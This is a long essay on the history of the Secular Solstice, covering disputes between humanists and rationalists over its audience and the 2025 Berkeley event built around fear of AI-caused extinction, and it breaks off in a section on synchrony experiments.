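*Winter Solstice 2013 Kickstarter* began its appeal for money with the story of winter and the first astronomers, which any atheist who liked science could enjoy. The Center for Inquiry, a secularist organisation, supported that year's New York event. The press was already interested in what atheists do in December, and GetReligion's *NYTs on atheists at holidays* (2013) made fun of the *New York Times* for covering something so obvious.

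In 2014 Arnold found two co-sponsors in New York, Ethical Culture and Sunday Assembly. Ethical Culture is an old humanist movement with its own hall. Sunday Assembly, which began in London, is a kind of church for nonbelievers that offers uplifting talks and pop songs. About half the guests came from secular groups and half from the rationalist and effective altruist communities. Arnold wrote in *State of the Solstice 2014* that he planned to take ideas he had learned from LessWrong and express them in the language of the wider secular movement.

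Humanist organisations already promoted a December holiday called HumanLight, which Arnold thought hadn't caught on because people could celebrate it on any day and in any way they liked. So he made the arc the one fixed part of Solstice, especially the story told by the light of a single candle and the darkness that follows. Music was optional, including his own songs.

The most prominent coverage was Religion News Service's *Secular Solstice: Doing good for goodness' sake* (2014), which the *Washington Post* carried on its website. The reporter presented Solstice as a new observance for humanists, atheists and sceptics in general. But she had attended the Bay Area event, in Oakland, which Arnold considered the most transhumanist of that year's five. He had warned her that it would lean towards technology, and she had said she would focus on the holiday's growth. About half of the people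 she saw were rationalists or effective altruists, and Arnold thought the rest were mostly friends of friends. One organiser told her that the area's "rational communities" had a lot to celebrate and few ways of doing it, which suggests a narrower audience than the one she described.

A post on the Secular Solstice blog once proposed dividing the year into three seasons, one for each part of Sunday Assembly's motto ("Live Better", "Help Often" and "Wonder More"), with a big holiday between seasons. The idea came from members of the Assembly in Portland.

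### "We're all awesome"

Arnold ran the 2014 New York event with Phil Robinson, a bandleader who had worked on secular ritual for years but wasn't a rationalist. Scott Alexander summed up the result in an imaginary dialogue. In it, Arnold announces that there is no God and that everyone will die, and Robinson tells people to turn to their neighbours and say how awesome they are. Arnold then says that everyone they love will die screaming, and Robinson tells them they only need to be themselves. Arnold called the dialogue exaggerated but "hilariously on point".

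Arnold tried again in 2015, in Ethical Culture's auditorium. Lyz Liddell, a secular activist from Ohio, co-hosted, and a professional band played throughout. Arnold promised that at most one essay would mention the probable non-existence of God, and he held a party downstairs for people who wanted to meet rationalists but didn't want to sing. He still hoped to get humanists more excited about the far future by putting transhumanist ideas into words they would like.

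The feedback from 2014 had surprised him. People who had never heard of transhumanism didn't mind it, and some failed to notice even fairly direct attacks on death. The people who felt uncomfortable either knew the ideas and disliked them or worried about what their friends would think. One such guest compared it to introducing a partner to your parents and being the only one mortified by your parents' quirks. The guest also personally didn't think people should live forever, and found arguments for atheism about as interesting as an explanation of addition.

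People who don't notice a message may still not feel at home, however. After the 2013 event, Alexander had already suggested that an event for all atheists might struggle because atheism by itself gives people very little in common. He felt closer to a politically moderate Reform Jew than to an atheist Marxist. He thought the strongest communities tend to have odd beliefs and their own vocabulary, and that this was why Mormons had stronger communities than Unitarians, though he admitted he might be cherry-picking. In 2012 he had sat in Arnold's home singing a song that perhaps a few hundred people in the world could enjoy, and had loved every one of those people. He liked the 2013 event too, but few songs like that would suit an auditorium of assorted atheists.

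Humanists and rationalists did not divide neatly into those who wanted cheerfulness and those who wanted the dark. A friend of Arnold's, an atheist who missed Jewish services, went to the 2013 event and preferred it to Sunday Assembly because it didn't require so much happy clapping. The friend found winter hard and was glad the event acknowledged that. Humanists could evidently also use the format when they ran it themselves. The secular groups in San Diego held their 2014 Solstice with fewer songs and more stories and group activities, and drew nearly as many people as the Bay Area did.

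Arnold later wrote that his own attempt "basically didn't work", despite a good deal of advertising. He was commenting on an essay whose author recalled a speaker at a student atheist club suggesting ultimate frisbee as a substitute for religion. Arnold suspected that most people do just want frisbee and tea, but he couldn't tell whether they didn't want existential intensity or he hadn't been skilled enough at providing it. Another commenter took cathedrals and candlelit chanting as evidence that many people want it. Someone else replied that most people never built a cathedral, and that many in the pews may have felt nothing and kept quiet about it.

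### Hippies and techies

By January 2017 Arnold was advising organisers to choose one main audience rather than try to please everyone. In *Who to optimize for at Solstice* (2017), he suggested that they give that audience as powerful an evening as they could and avoid putting off anybody else without good reason. For New York he chose effective altruists interested in the future. He put traditional humanists second and expected them to care most about equality, sustainability and the environment.

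A week later he asked his mailing list what might make those humanists feel the event was theirs. Arnold (2017), in *Humanist vs Transhumanism. Hippies vs Techies*, proposed four values to work with: universal love, sustainability, reverence for nature, and collectivism. The list's members mostly disliked them. Jacob Kopczynski thought unconditional love was worthless and that "sustainability" meant planning for failure. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz called collectivism "History's Greatest Monster". Laura Baur described telling her aunt, an old-school hippie, that technology was making everything better. Her aunt replied that technology was the problem because it had destroyed community.

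Arnold was more sympathetic to the hippies. He had accepted the idea of living forever only after reading Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, the one transhumanist work he knew that dealt with overpopulation. He wanted to say more at Solstice about the far future and the badness of death, but thought many humanists would immediately wonder about crowding, carbon emissions and decrepit old people kept alive by machines. Since an evening of songs can't settle such questions, he spoke in metaphors, for instance about memories and stories that last as long as possible, but he admitted that hardly anyone understood them.

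He also confessed to a "stretch goal" of nudging the American left towards better critical thinking. He usually told organisers not to use Solstice to push people in any direction, though, and in the same discussion he called it unethical to use ritual to change minds about death. He defended his own method as mostly harmless and possibly ineffectual.

Mowshowitz suggested that humanists might find Solstice slightly off because it had too little that they loved or because something in it repelled them, and organisers could address either problem. But if humanists expected it to endorse all their causes or condemn their political opponents, any change that satisfied them would ruin it. He went through the four values and found that Solstice already included harmless versions of most of them. Stonehenge, for example, is about as sustainable as a building can be. If that wasn't enough, he said,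 organisers needed to find out what was wrong before trying to fix it.

Arnold had little feedback from humanists and artists. It came from about nine people, four of whom were his parents, grandmother and sister. He believed there must be hundreds of thousands of potential guests in New York, but they weren't the people writing to him.

Another member, Rasmus Eide, told Arnold that he was trying to make one ritual feel like home to two incompatible groups. Eide said Arnold could give up on making it feel like home, alienate one of the groups, or hold two rituals. Mowshowitz agreed and wished he had said so himself.

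The New York Solstice seems to have become more of a rationalist event. Religion News Service's *'Hacking the good' from religion at a secular solstice* (2018), an account of an evening for about 100 people, mentions no groups other than rationalists and effective altruists. Daniel Speyer, the engineering lecturer who presided, wrote in *What is Solstice?* (2024) that Solstice is "designed by and for rationalists". The older Secular Solstice website still describes a holiday for anyone whose outlook is rooted in science, progress and compassion. Some humanists also hold their own solstices. RealClearReligion's *A Solstice for the Rest of Us* (2021) describes a Sunday Assembly celebration in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, held on a December morning, where parents explained the rituals to small children.

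### A church, a show or a family night

Choosing rationalists as the audience still left open what the event should offer them. In *Bay Solstice 2017 Thoughts*, the LessWrong user PDV (2017) called that December's Bay Area event a flop. PDV complained that more than 80% of the programme was the same as the year before, with less polished speeches. Because of a change of venue, the event had also lost its candle ritual, which PDV considered the most important expression of the arc. Children ran along the upstairs walkways, laughing. The audience applauded at every change of mood, which PDV found as inappropriate as a polka at a Yom Kippur service.

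One commenter replying to the list of faults thought people were confused about whether they were at a religious ritual, a play or a community gathering. Applause is normal at a play, and parents take noisy children out. At a community gathering the children are part of the point, and churches provide a room and a couple of trusted adults for them. People need to know beforehand what a ritual means. The commenter thought Solstice was in practice a play, with a producer, ticket sales and an audience that had very little responsibility for what happened.

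This explains the complaints better than PDV's idea that the evening was simply badly done, but the problem is still hard. Arnold had been to Solstices that banned applause, and said that after a good song he felt awkward about not clapping and didn't feel anything sacred. Another reader had once imagined a far more rational event, whose organisers would tell guests in advance which emotions they meant to stir, so that the guests could consent. The reader was thinking of trying it with five friends and a lonely stranger.

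Arnold liked the idea of small groups. He told the thread that he had created the big event so that people would learn what a Solstice was and then hold intimate ones. He said it had become "more of a thing" than he intended, which he thought at the time was good. By 2019 he was calling the big celebrations mere advertising for the family night, a view Kaufman disputed in *Big Community Solstice*.

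Kaufman argued from his family's history that atheists need a church more than they need another Christmas. His Jewish relatives had adopted Christmas as an American holiday, and his Quaker relatives had kept it as they became less religious. Christians had once done the same with pagan feasts, so he thought an existing holiday was more likely to take on a new meaning than to be replaced by a new one. An atheist in The Morning News' *Um for the Holidays*, which also interviewed Arnold, similarly pointed out that people enjoy Halloween without believing in ghosts.

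Arnold had loved his own family's Christmas too, but he wanted an evening with the same depth and a message he endorsed. A commenter on *Big Community Solstice* wrote from Berlin, where about 17 people had just held their seventh Solstice. Most of them spent Christmas with their families. The commenter doubted that 21 December could replace Christmas, because the 21st isn't a public holiday and people who are alone at Christmas need company then. But one newcomer had said that the Solstice felt like the most meaningful day of their life.

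Arnold said he would count 17 people as small. In years when the Bay Area event didn't give him what he wanted, he held a private one for about 15. In *Boston Solstice 2018* (jefftk, 2018), Kaufman wrote that he had enjoyed helping with Boston's Solstice in a university chapel but missed the feeling of a crowded living room, and he moved it back to a house. So the two differed less in practice than in principle. Kaufman wanted something like church in his living room, and Arnold didn't much mind how many people came as long as somebody held the family evening too.

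### Sixty-five per cent custom

At an afterparty in 2021, guests argued for five hours about whether Solstice belonged to rationalists, effective altruists or secular people in general, and whether the event could leave out "Brighter Than Today". The argument led Arnold to write "The True Spirit of Solstice?" (LessWrong, December 2022), in which he wondered whether such questions were only a matter of taste.

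He thought people want a holiday to connect them to something vast and old but also to be oddly specific to their own group, and that these two wants conflict. A stranger's ritual can be charming, but one that nearly fits and then includes something a guest dislikes is cringeworthy, and many people find that Solstice nearly fits. They could hold tiny events to their exact taste, but then they would lose the crowd and the chance to meet people to invite. He saw the big Solstices as an uneasy compromise between the two wants.

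Arnold estimated that Solstice is 65% "vague social consensus" and 35% "objective aesthetic reality", figures he cheerfully called made up. The objective part has three elements. The first is the date. Arnold called the winter solstice a Schelling point, a choice that people make separately because it stands out. Many cultures mark the longest night, and he thought aliens on a tilted planet might do so too. The second is truth. People can believe what they like about many things, but anyone who wants to get something done must eventually deal with the physical world. The third is a reason to care about the other two. Arnold expected disagreement about this and settled on human survival and flourishing as the least contentious way to put it. People celebrate having lived through hard winters and look honestly at the dangers they face now.

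The argument is a good defence of holding a winter festival that respects facts. But a humanist could accept all three parts, so it doesn't really establish whose festival it should be. Rationalists and humanists disagree about which dangers are real and what a flourishing future would look like, so the third part revives most of the original dispute. Arnold thought AI would probably kill everyone this century. He wanted Solstice to include specific claims, but only those most attendees agreed with, which favours the people who already come. The date is also less fixed than the theory suggests, since Berkeley often holds its event two weeks early, in a green and rainy season.

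One reader had just been to New York's Solstice and was certain it was for both rationalists and effective altruists. Another called it a rationalist holiday in fact and by right. A third said the post read like something by an alien, "only apparently I am the alien", and couldn't relate to any of it.

### A Christian in the audience

Heninger objected to the lyrics of the 2023 Berkeley event, but more fundamentally to its arc. He lives in a rationalist group house and works at an AI safety office, and he went because about five people wanted to know what he would think of it. In *General Thoughts on Secular Solstice*, Heninger (2024) compared the arc with a story from his own Christian tradition, in which hardship makes people humble and they turn to God. Solstice descends into the same darkness, but he thought it ended in pride, with humanity solving all its problems by its own efforts.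 The programme included a cautious passage about accepting what people can't change, but he felt that this caution disappeared as soon as the songs reached the transhumanist future.

His strongest reason for distrusting that hope doesn't require belief in God. The evening included warnings that AI might kill everyone, then turned to hopes for a paradise that seemed to depend on AI. He pointed out that dreams of such a paradise are a large part of why people build dangerous AI, and that rationalists had helped to spread those dreams. If people find that their hopes are killing them, he suggested, they might consider different ones.

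A veteran organiser of small Boston Solstices told Heninger that he was right to feel he didn't belong. The evening's central message, the organiser wrote, is that humanity has no "plot armor", the protection that keeps a story's hero alive. Christianity teaches that people do have it, because death isn't final and God can step in. A Solstice that preached acceptance over striving would therefore work against one of its main purposes.

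Many Christians would object to that summary of their faith, since they don't expect God to prevent every disaster. The reply also combines two separate beliefs, since a person can think that nobody will rescue humanity and still doubt that humanity will manage by itself. Some Solstice readings already express this doubt. "Defiance", for example, includes the words "we may lose". Organisers could make such lines more prominent near the end, which would answer much of the charge of pride without bringing in God.

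Heninger asked for only modest changes. He wanted organisers to cut the needless insults, such as a song that told people to let their faith die, and hoped they would credit a few Christians for moral progress and mention that the evening resembles a plain Protestant service. He was pleased that some changes had already happened. For example, "Time Wrote the Rocks" no longer claimed that the Church had tortured Galileo.

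Readers of *General Thoughts on Secular Solstice* disagreed about hostility to religion among rationalists. One thought it was as natural as hostility to factory farming in a vegan group. Another replied that a physics journal rejects the methods of philosophy without printing insults to philosophers, and that LessWrong would have lost a popular contributor if it had driven Heninger away.

Organisers also hear the opposite complaint, that Solstice is too religious. One reader said a substantial minority feel this way. According to the reader, a beautiful church would have been the perfect venue when the event was smaller, but it had a large cross that nobody could move, and many people objected to it. A pagan friend told the reader that the same argument comes up at big pagan solstice rituals.

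## How has it dealt with the fear that AI will end humanity?

For most of its history, Solstice treated AI as one danger among several, and usually as a distant one. In Berkeley in December 2025, Arnold instead built the evening around the possibility that AI would soon kill everyone in the room. He had spent three years thinking about how to do it. Afterwards he said it would be a mistake to do it every year.

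### From the far future to the next twelve years

In 2011, Arnold's guests approached the idea of a hostile AI through songs about fish men. By 2025, much of what had seemed comfortably far off to him then was happening.

The speech *Eternal Winter*, which seems to be a version of Arnold's December 2017 speech, is from somewhere in between. It mentions AI, alongside biological terrorism, as a problem that might be even harder than climate change. The speaker had been shaken that year by a gut feeling that no competent grown-ups were going to make sure things turned out all right. The speaker also explained why the second half of Solstice has so many stars in it, which people often asked afterward. The first half is about real problems, and the second half can't solve them because nobody knows the answers yet. Singing about stars avoids turning anyone's best guess about the future into a tradition,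 which worked well enough while the answers weren't urgent.

The online Solstice of 2020 still drew on Lovecraft. *North America 2020* (2020), its programme, lists Arnold's "Necronomicon" as the first song of the bright section. It is a light seasonal song that has little to do with incomprehensible horrors. Arnold's main speech that night, *I Don't Know (2020 Solstice Speech)* (2020), was much more serious, but it was about Covid and didn't mention AI. In April nobody had known how easily the virus spread or whether masks worked. He found it even harder to know what housemates and friends owed each other when they disagreed about the risk. He told the audience that he had hurt people that year and couldn't yet tell which of those decisions had been mistakes. He had looked hard for a conclusion that he could offer them and believe in, but hadn't found one. Five years later he spoke to an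 audience just as frankly about AI, a much worse threat.

The Bay Area's 2022 event opened with a speech that was funnier and more worried. The online song collection lists it as *Introduction (Bay 2022)* (2022) and names no author, but Scott Alexander, who ran the event and wrote its linking speeches, very probably wrote it. The speaker said that people had celebrated midwinter for 5,012 years, counting 5,000 since Stonehenge and 12 for the community's own version. The speaker also joked that the world fakes an apocalypse every year. The days shorten, the plants die and the leaves turn the colour of blood, but at the solstice the star charts confirm that it was a prank, and the world calls "Sike!" and brings another spring.

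The speaker was no longer sure the prank was funny. The past year had brought a spike in a deadly pandemic, then a war involving a nuclear power, and then an autumn the speaker preferred not to discuss. In 2011 Arnold had asked whether the world would last another 5,000 years, but by 2022 some people wondered whether it would last another 12. The speaker never mentioned AI, but an audience of rationalists would have understood the reference. The speaker's only firm promise was that everyone had survived the darkest night of 2022, though they might still die of other things.

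### Could a Solstice end in the dark?

That same month Arnold gave LessWrong readers a list of questions from the previous year's afterparty. One was whether a Solstice might someday have a bad ending. People would stay in the dark and accept that the future might be like that, instead of climbing back towards the light.

Two readers did not think a hopeful ending was compulsory. One, who had been to several Seattle Solstices, thought a Solstice without one could be interesting, but insisted that organisers would have to warn people in advance. If this reader got invested in the evening and it never brought them back up, they said, it would mess them up, and the event would probably do more harm than good. The other could imagine it as an occasional or one-time event, with altered words for "Brighter Than Today". It reminded them of the last episode of the sitcom *Dinosaurs*, in which out-of-control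 technology brings on an ice age and the main characters huddle together as they freeze. Only a few people answered the question, and people who answer long questionnaires about Solstice may not be representative.

Nobody tried it in the next two years. Tchetchetkine's 2023 Bay Area event was explicitly about whether humanity would survive. Tchetchetkine (2023), in *Introduction (Bay 2023)*, welcomed the largest audience so far, according to that morning's ticket numbers. Arnold, in *Follow-through on Bay Solstice*, was puzzled by complaints that the evening wasn't dark enough, because he thought it was the darkest big Bay Area Solstice since 2019. He guessed that people had missed the darkness because it took a form they weren't expecting.

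Ozy Brennan, who led the 2024 event, focused on the daily lives of people who don't expect to have much influence on the future. Arnold thought it was good and found it moving. But people who worried about existential risk and hoped to do something heroic about it told him they were sad that the evening hadn't been for them. Some had felt the same way in 2023. This was strange, since Arnold had started Solstice partly to help people like them feel the weight of existential risk.

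### Why Arnold took charge

Arnold had worried since 2022 that Solstice couldn't handle people thinking about extinction in near mode, as something concrete, close and their own concern rather than abstract and distant. He had tried to prepare the event for this from the beginning. But once his p(doom) rose above 50%, he felt that Solstice was no longer helping him in the way he wanted.

The usual arc shows people getting through terrible winters and suggests that they may get through the next one. Someone who thinks extinction is more likely than not has to hear the bright songs at the end as a description of the less likely outcome. They can still enjoy the songs in far mode, but in near mode they may be wondering whether their children will grow up.

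Arnold also relied on a principle popular with rationalists, that a "yes" means nothing unless "no" was a possible answer. If the organisers ask every year whether humanity will survive, and the songs always end with humanity among the stars, they haven't really asked. He thought there were two honest options. Someone could admit to not knowing how 500 people could face the question and stay healthy if the answer was no, and announce that Solstice would leave it out. Or the organisers could ask it properly at least once, which Arnold decided to try.

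Before the event, a LessWrong reader asked what made him think there was a healthy way to believe the world is about to end. The reader suspected that this belief always does some damage to the mind, just as a car crash is never healthy for the body. A second reader thought history offered plenty of examples to learn from, such as encircled armies and besieged cities, where people knew they would probably die but still had to stay calm, help each other and do their jobs. This reader had only read about sieges, but was sure that people could handle one better or worse, and took "healthy" to mean the best way available.

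The first reader mostly agreed but still disliked the word "healthy", because Americans tend to assume that a healthy state feels good or at least acceptable, and every way of facing extinction might feel bad. Arnold replied that people didn't seem to have the luxury of avoiding the question. He added that he would have chosen the other option if he hadn't thought he had a decent chance of succeeding with this one.

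The siege is a helpful comparison for people who already share Arnold's view. But people in a besieged city can see the army outside the walls, and much of the Berkeley audience wasn't sure the threat from AI was real. Arnold expected fewer than a quarter of the audience to be as pessimistic as he was. He thought another substantial group didn't know how to think about the question and might think more clearly with some help.

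He said he didn't want to convert anyone. He wanted people to grieve in advance, as Stoics do by deliberately imagining their losses, so that a vague fear would have less power over them. He then meant to show them several healthy ways of living with the possibility, celebrate life as vividly as he could, and end with as much hope as he could.

This is difficult to keep separate from persuasion. In 2022 Arnold had written that claims at a Solstice should focus on matters where the participants more or less agree. By his own estimate, the claim that humanity probably won't survive failed that test, so he presented it as his own belief, which is fair. But people are bound to give more weight to the founder of their holiday, speaking in the dark, than to a blog post expressing the same opinion. Arnold was aware of the danger. He called the arc "somewhat-hypnotic" and thought organisers shouldn't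 use it to shape what people believe.

His main precaution was to hold three rehearsals, each time trying to invite some people he thought would dislike the central arc, and to change the wording afterwards. In the last half-hour before the event, he was still reworking a speech with someone who had felt a bit alienated at the dress rehearsal. That person later told him the final version had met a wide range of people where they were.

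### The evening of 6 December 2025

The notice for *Berkeley Solstice Weekend* advertised songs about the story of humanity and some "dark, difficult truths". A few days before the event, Arnold wrote more specifically in a LessWrong post that the evening would involve looking at human extinction in near mode. That post gave the warning that the Seattle reader had asked for in 2022, but someone who had seen only the notice might have expected an ordinary Solstice.

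According to Royster, organisers hurried around the lobby handing out battery-powered fairy lights. The first song was Monty Python's "Always Look on the Bright Side of Life", which crucified men sing in the film it comes from, and the second was "Bring the Light". Arnold told the audience about the Cold War origins of "Do You Hear What I Hear?", the carol he had loved in 2011 but could not believe. Another speaker described having a friend's body frozen after death, a practice called cryonics that some rationalists choose in the hope that future medicine can revive them.

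The theatre's chandeliers dimmed slightly with each sombre item. Eventually Arnold sat down in the dark on the edge of the stage. His voice was breaking as he told nearly 500 people, "I don't think we're gonna make it," and said this could be the last Solstice.

The next song was "The Last Lifeboat". *Retrospective on Copenhagen Secular Solstice 2025* explains that the host left it out of that year's Copenhagen gathering to keep the mood more hopeful, so it must be one of the bleaker songs in use.

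Afterward, the house lights slowly rose and people switched their fairy lights back on. The later songs and speeches included "Not Resigned" and "Brighter Than Today". Royster heard growing defiance at this stage, but not quite hope.

About two hours in, Robert Miles, an AI safety researcher with a popular YouTube channel, read a version of C. S. Lewis's 1948 essay on nuclear war that replaced the bomb with AI. In this version, AI should find people working, teaching, singing or playing with children when it comes. The audience was supposed to try to prevent the end as well as prepare for it, since the list also includes "calling our elected representative", which makes sense only if people can still do something about the threat.

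Then several members of the community gave short statements on "Living in a Possibly Doomed World". Yudkowsky stood up and said, "Going insane because the world is ending is a skill issue." "Skill issue" is what video game players say to someone who blames the game for their loss.

Yudkowsky posted an essay called "Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity" on LessWrong at 6.46 p.m. Berkeley time, 14 minutes before the advertised start of the ceremony. The podcast Askwho Casts AI divides the essay into three pieces of advice, which are to behave like an intelligent character who knows what kind of story they are in, to avoid making the end of the world about yourself, and to just decide to be sane. Yudkowsky admits in the title that these methods can't be taught, so they aren't much use to a frightened person who lacks them, though it may help a little to see that someone who expects the worst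 can still make jokes.

The evening ended with hundreds of people singing "Five Thousand Years", about turning to wave goodbye to a dying sun with the journey only just begun. Arnold had asked in 2022 about holding a Solstice with a bad ending, but this wasn't one. He told people he thought the bad ending was the likely one, then brought them back to the light in more or less the usual way.

### What he left out

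Arnold had too much material for even a very long evening, but his greatest regret was that he had tried and failed to include a statement on living in a possibly doomed world from someone who wasn't working on existential risk at all. He considered not working on it a legitimate choice, whether someone doesn't know what to do about the risk or would rather live in the present. A few people considered speaking, but the mood of the event didn't feel right to them.

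He later listed some speeches they might have given. In one, the speaker would have told people they don't need a "Thing To Do" about existential risk. Another would have come from someone who had failed at various ambitions, stopped having any, and been happier since. A third speaker would have pointed out that if anything is doomed it is humanity, and that the world will carry on. Any of these would have improved the programme. Most of the audience wasn't as pessimistic as Arnold, and presumably many of them had ordinary jobs.

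An AI nearly took part as well. Three months before the event, Arnold gave the script to Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and asked it to identify any missing themes and write a song and a speech about them. Claude answered that the programme had songs about catastrophe, grief and determination but none about the unglamorous daily work of trying. Arnold agreed. He didn't think much of the song, but he enjoyed the speech. In it, the speaker asks a fictional friend named Sarah, who studies the inner workings of AI models, how her research is going. She says that her team got the model to light up in interesting ways but doesn't know what that means yet, and then adds, "So… Tuesday, I guess?"

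Arnold wanted to use the speech to show how well a model could help people make meaning. He thought its help was not very good, but much better than what Claude had written for the 2022 Solstice. He felt that if people were going to start treating extinction as real, they should also start treating AIs as participants in the human world. That needed more time than he had, so he cut the segment.

### How people took it

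Royster, who heard about the feedback form's results from Arnold, reports that a small minority felt "alienated" or "annoyed", while plenty of others found the evening moving or even "healing". Neither gives numbers, so the response can't be compared with mingyuan's detailed results from 2019. The form may also understate the unhappiness, because anyone who left early would have had little reason to fill it in.

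In the first few days, Arnold heard praise from people with quite different views: Anthropic employees, people close to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, some who rarely think about AI, and some who are much more optimistic than he is. He pointed out that he wouldn't expect to hear complaints so soon. In the comments on *Livestream for Bay Secular Solstice*, a viewer who had wanted to attend for several years called the event beautiful.

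Amanda Luce had been unsure about an evening on AI because she thought it might exclude newcomers and "normies". Royster quotes her blog post about walking through Berkeley afterwards to the party at Lighthaven. "That service was for us," she wrote. "It was for the AI Doomers." She thought that people sometimes need to hold rituals for themselves. Her post strongly endorses the evening, but it also confirms her original worry. A service for doomers is less clearly for other people, and Arnold's estimate suggests that most of those attending were not doomers.

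The most detailed criticism is a comment on *Follow-through on Bay Solstice* by someone who had watched the 2022 event online and attended the 2024 one in person, and had been moved by both. At this Solstice, they took Arnold's warning seriously and braced themselves, but the middle hour brought back grief and anger that they thought they had dealt with. After that, the hopeful section at the end seemed to them intellectual and weakly argued. They had left the 2024 Solstice feeling defiant, but they left this one angry and sad, and summed it up as "Depression as a service". They were still glad that Arnold had tried it, and thought it just wasn't for them.

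Arnold heard that other people had left halfway through because the evening seemed too despairing, so they missed everything he had included to help them. During the dark part he had encouraged people to step out or stop listening if they needed to, which was kind but may have made them more likely to leave. He thought his biggest mistake was not telling them then that he had worked hard to leave them better off by the end of the night. He apologised, offered to talk to anyone who had come away worse off, and promised them a refund.

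After the 2019 Solstice, Arnold thought a better afterparty would help people who were upset, but in 2025 the afterparty was one of the worst parts. He had planned a quiet conversation around a firepit, but all the firepits were full when he arrived, and it was too loud for announcements. Several people looked for the conversation and couldn't find it. Many guests hadn't been to the ceremony, and some didn't know there had been one. The commenter who had left angry and sad also met a vocal minority who had come to make fun of it. Arnold regretted not putting more work into the party and said he might prefer to keep the Saturday night mainly for people who had been at Solstice. Others suggested quiet rooms with doors that close.

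One critic chose not to come because they thought rationalists were fixated on pessimism, and that it was unhealthy for the community's biggest holiday to encourage this. They also felt that people were gaining status by being sad in public, as though competing to make the audience cry. Arnold called this a real concern. He thinks the community's pessimism is about right as a prediction, but that something may still be wrong with its culture. He gave the example of the pandemic, when he thinks rationalists were right to lock down early but were later harmed by fear they couldn't let go of. A year in, many seemed stuck in shared arrangements that were probably too cautious.

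### "I believe that we will win"

Two days after the event, Zvi Mowshowitz published *Little Echo* (2025), a short essay about attending it. He agrees with Arnold that humanity probably won't survive, though he thinks it could easily go either way and that people can still improve the odds. But in the middle of the evening, another sentence had come into his head: "I believe that we will win." It comes from an advertisement for the US men's football team at the 2014 World Cup, which the team did not win.

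Mowshowitz was crying as he wrote. He says he has a wonderful life, and that almost every day he mostly turns away from it to read and write about AI because he thinks someone has to. He encouraged people to set aside three hours for the recording and sing along, especially if they disagreed with the outlook behind it or disliked it.

It is odd for him to say "I believe that we will win" just after telling his readers that humanity loses by default. The comments under the LessWrong copy of *Little Echo* are mostly about whether a rationalist can say it honestly. One reader had been thinking about Yudkowsky's rule that beliefs are only for being true, and that anyone who needs a good thing to happen should use a plan.

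But the same reader thought Anna Salamon was right to distinguish two things that people call beliefs. Salamon once helped run a test session for the Center for Applied Rationality, where the staff asked volunteers to write down something they believed. She expected predictions, but the volunteers wrote things like "the environment" and "kindness", and she thought they had misunderstood what beliefs are. She later decided that "believing in" something is a separate and sensible activity, closer to choosing what to invest in, and that a person can do it and still predict accurately. Arnold used the same phrase about the end of the Berkeley programme, where he wanted as much hope and "believing in" as he could manage.

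Another reader had a theory about why people mix the two up. Suppose some friends want to start a band and think it's worth the effort if the chance of success is at least 50%. Privately, each puts the chance at about 70% if everyone stays committed and close to zero if anyone drops out. Their estimates change over time, so eventually someone's will probably fall below 50%, and that person will leave. If the friends foresee this, they may as well not start. But if they all announce that they are certain to succeed, each would be embarrassed to quit, and the band may survive.

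The reader objected that the announcement isn't true and could mislead other people into bad investments. The reader also worried that the members might all come to think the band was hopeless without anyone daring to say so. Someone replied that the friends could simply look for ways to keep everyone's confidence up, and not start the band if the expected value was still too low.

A crowd singing about victory has the same difficulty as the band. Arnold's programme handled it fairly well by putting his honest forecast before the hopeful songs. People who had just heard him say he didn't think they would make it were unlikely to mistake "Five Thousand Years" for a prediction, but they could still believe in it in Salamon's sense.

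The essay's title is also a minor reference to "A Little Echo", a song Arnold wrote in 2012 for cryonics funerals. He told readers he hadn't found room for it in Berkeley. He was a bit sad about this, because the evening had accidentally become the most cryonics-heavy Solstice he had led.

### Once, but not every year

Arnold expected people to worry that Solstice would now be about extinction every December, and said that would be a bad mistake. He thought one Solstice needed to be about it, because many people had grief they hadn't dealt with, and because Solstice would have lost its integrity if it had always avoided the question. He repeated the warning to Royster after the event, writing that pessimism about AI shouldn't become the main theme because he didn't think that would "actually be healthy".

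He also thought organisers could use up the public's trust in Solstice. An evening made mainly for one group risks the reputation of the whole institution, and his had carried a psychological risk as well. He still prefers such an evening to one that tries to suit everyone equally. He thinks each year's organiser should try to move part of the audience deeply and make the evening worthwhile for the rest. Another group can have its turn the next year, though people who come only once may miss theirs.

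Other cities did not follow Berkeley's lead in 2025. Seattle's organisers chose progress as their theme. Boston, where Kaufman counted about 45 people, had an opening speech called "Welcome to Bravery" and no section on extinction by AI. In *Boston Solstice 2025 Retrospective* (2025), Kaufman describes a speaker who warned the audience that he would slip something false into the programme and asked them to catch him. Several people tried.

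Kaufman wanted more about failure. Boston sang about the *Carpathia*, the ship that rescued survivors of the *Titanic*, and he remarked that it is much easier to give people credit for a risk that paid off. A reader of his post looked for an opposite example, with some help from Claude, and thought the Penlee lifeboat disaster was the best. An experienced crew went out in a storm and got four people off a ship, and then everyone on both vessels died. A song about that would suit an audience that may work hard and still lose, and it wouldn't require anyone to accept a particular p(doom).

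The 2025 Solstice in Copenhagen included a comic song, "X Days of X-Risk". The host switched off the main light at the words "Unfriendly AI", though the central candle stayed lit throughout. Afterwards the host told the guests that the next year's Solstice would be darker and more concerned with the end of the world, but would still convey that people can act and have a responsibility to do so.

The Bay Area's next seasonal gathering was very different. *Bay Summer Solstice 2026* (2026) invited people to a shoreline park in Richmond, California, on 20 June to celebrate warmth, light and community. At 8 p.m. they were to march to the sea, singing and drumming, and watch the sunset.

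As of 19 November 2026, few details were available about the coming winter's events. Screwtape opened that day's list of events by describing Solstice as a night for singing about both triumphs and "looming disasters". The description mentions dangers from science or an uncaring universe, but not AI by name. The Boston entry gives a time and address but no theme. Berkeley wasn't on the list yet. Arnold's 2025 feedback form had a section for anyone who might want to run a future Bay Area Solstice.

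## Does it keep people committed to AI safety work?

Arnold started Solstice partly so that people would feel the weight of existential risk and act on it, and plenty of AI researchers now attend. The evening helps keep people in AI safety only if singing in the dark brings them closer and that closeness keeps some in the field who might otherwise leave. That effect would be welcome only if the work is worth continuing. Psychologists have run dozens of experiments on whether moving or singing together brings people closer. They know much less about whether closeness keeps anyone in a job, and studying ritual can't establish that the job is worth doing.

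### Does singing together bring people closer?

The best-known experiments are in Wiltermuth and Heath's *Synchrony and Cooperation* (2009). In the first, an experimenter took 30 young people for walks around a campus in groups of three, with some groups walking in step and others walking normally. A second experimenter then had them play a game in which each person secretly chose a number from 1 to 7. Everyone earned the most if all three chose 7, but anyone who chose 7 lost out if someone else chose a low number. In the first round, people who had walked in step chose 5.4 on average, and the others chose 3.6. There was no clear difference in later rounds.

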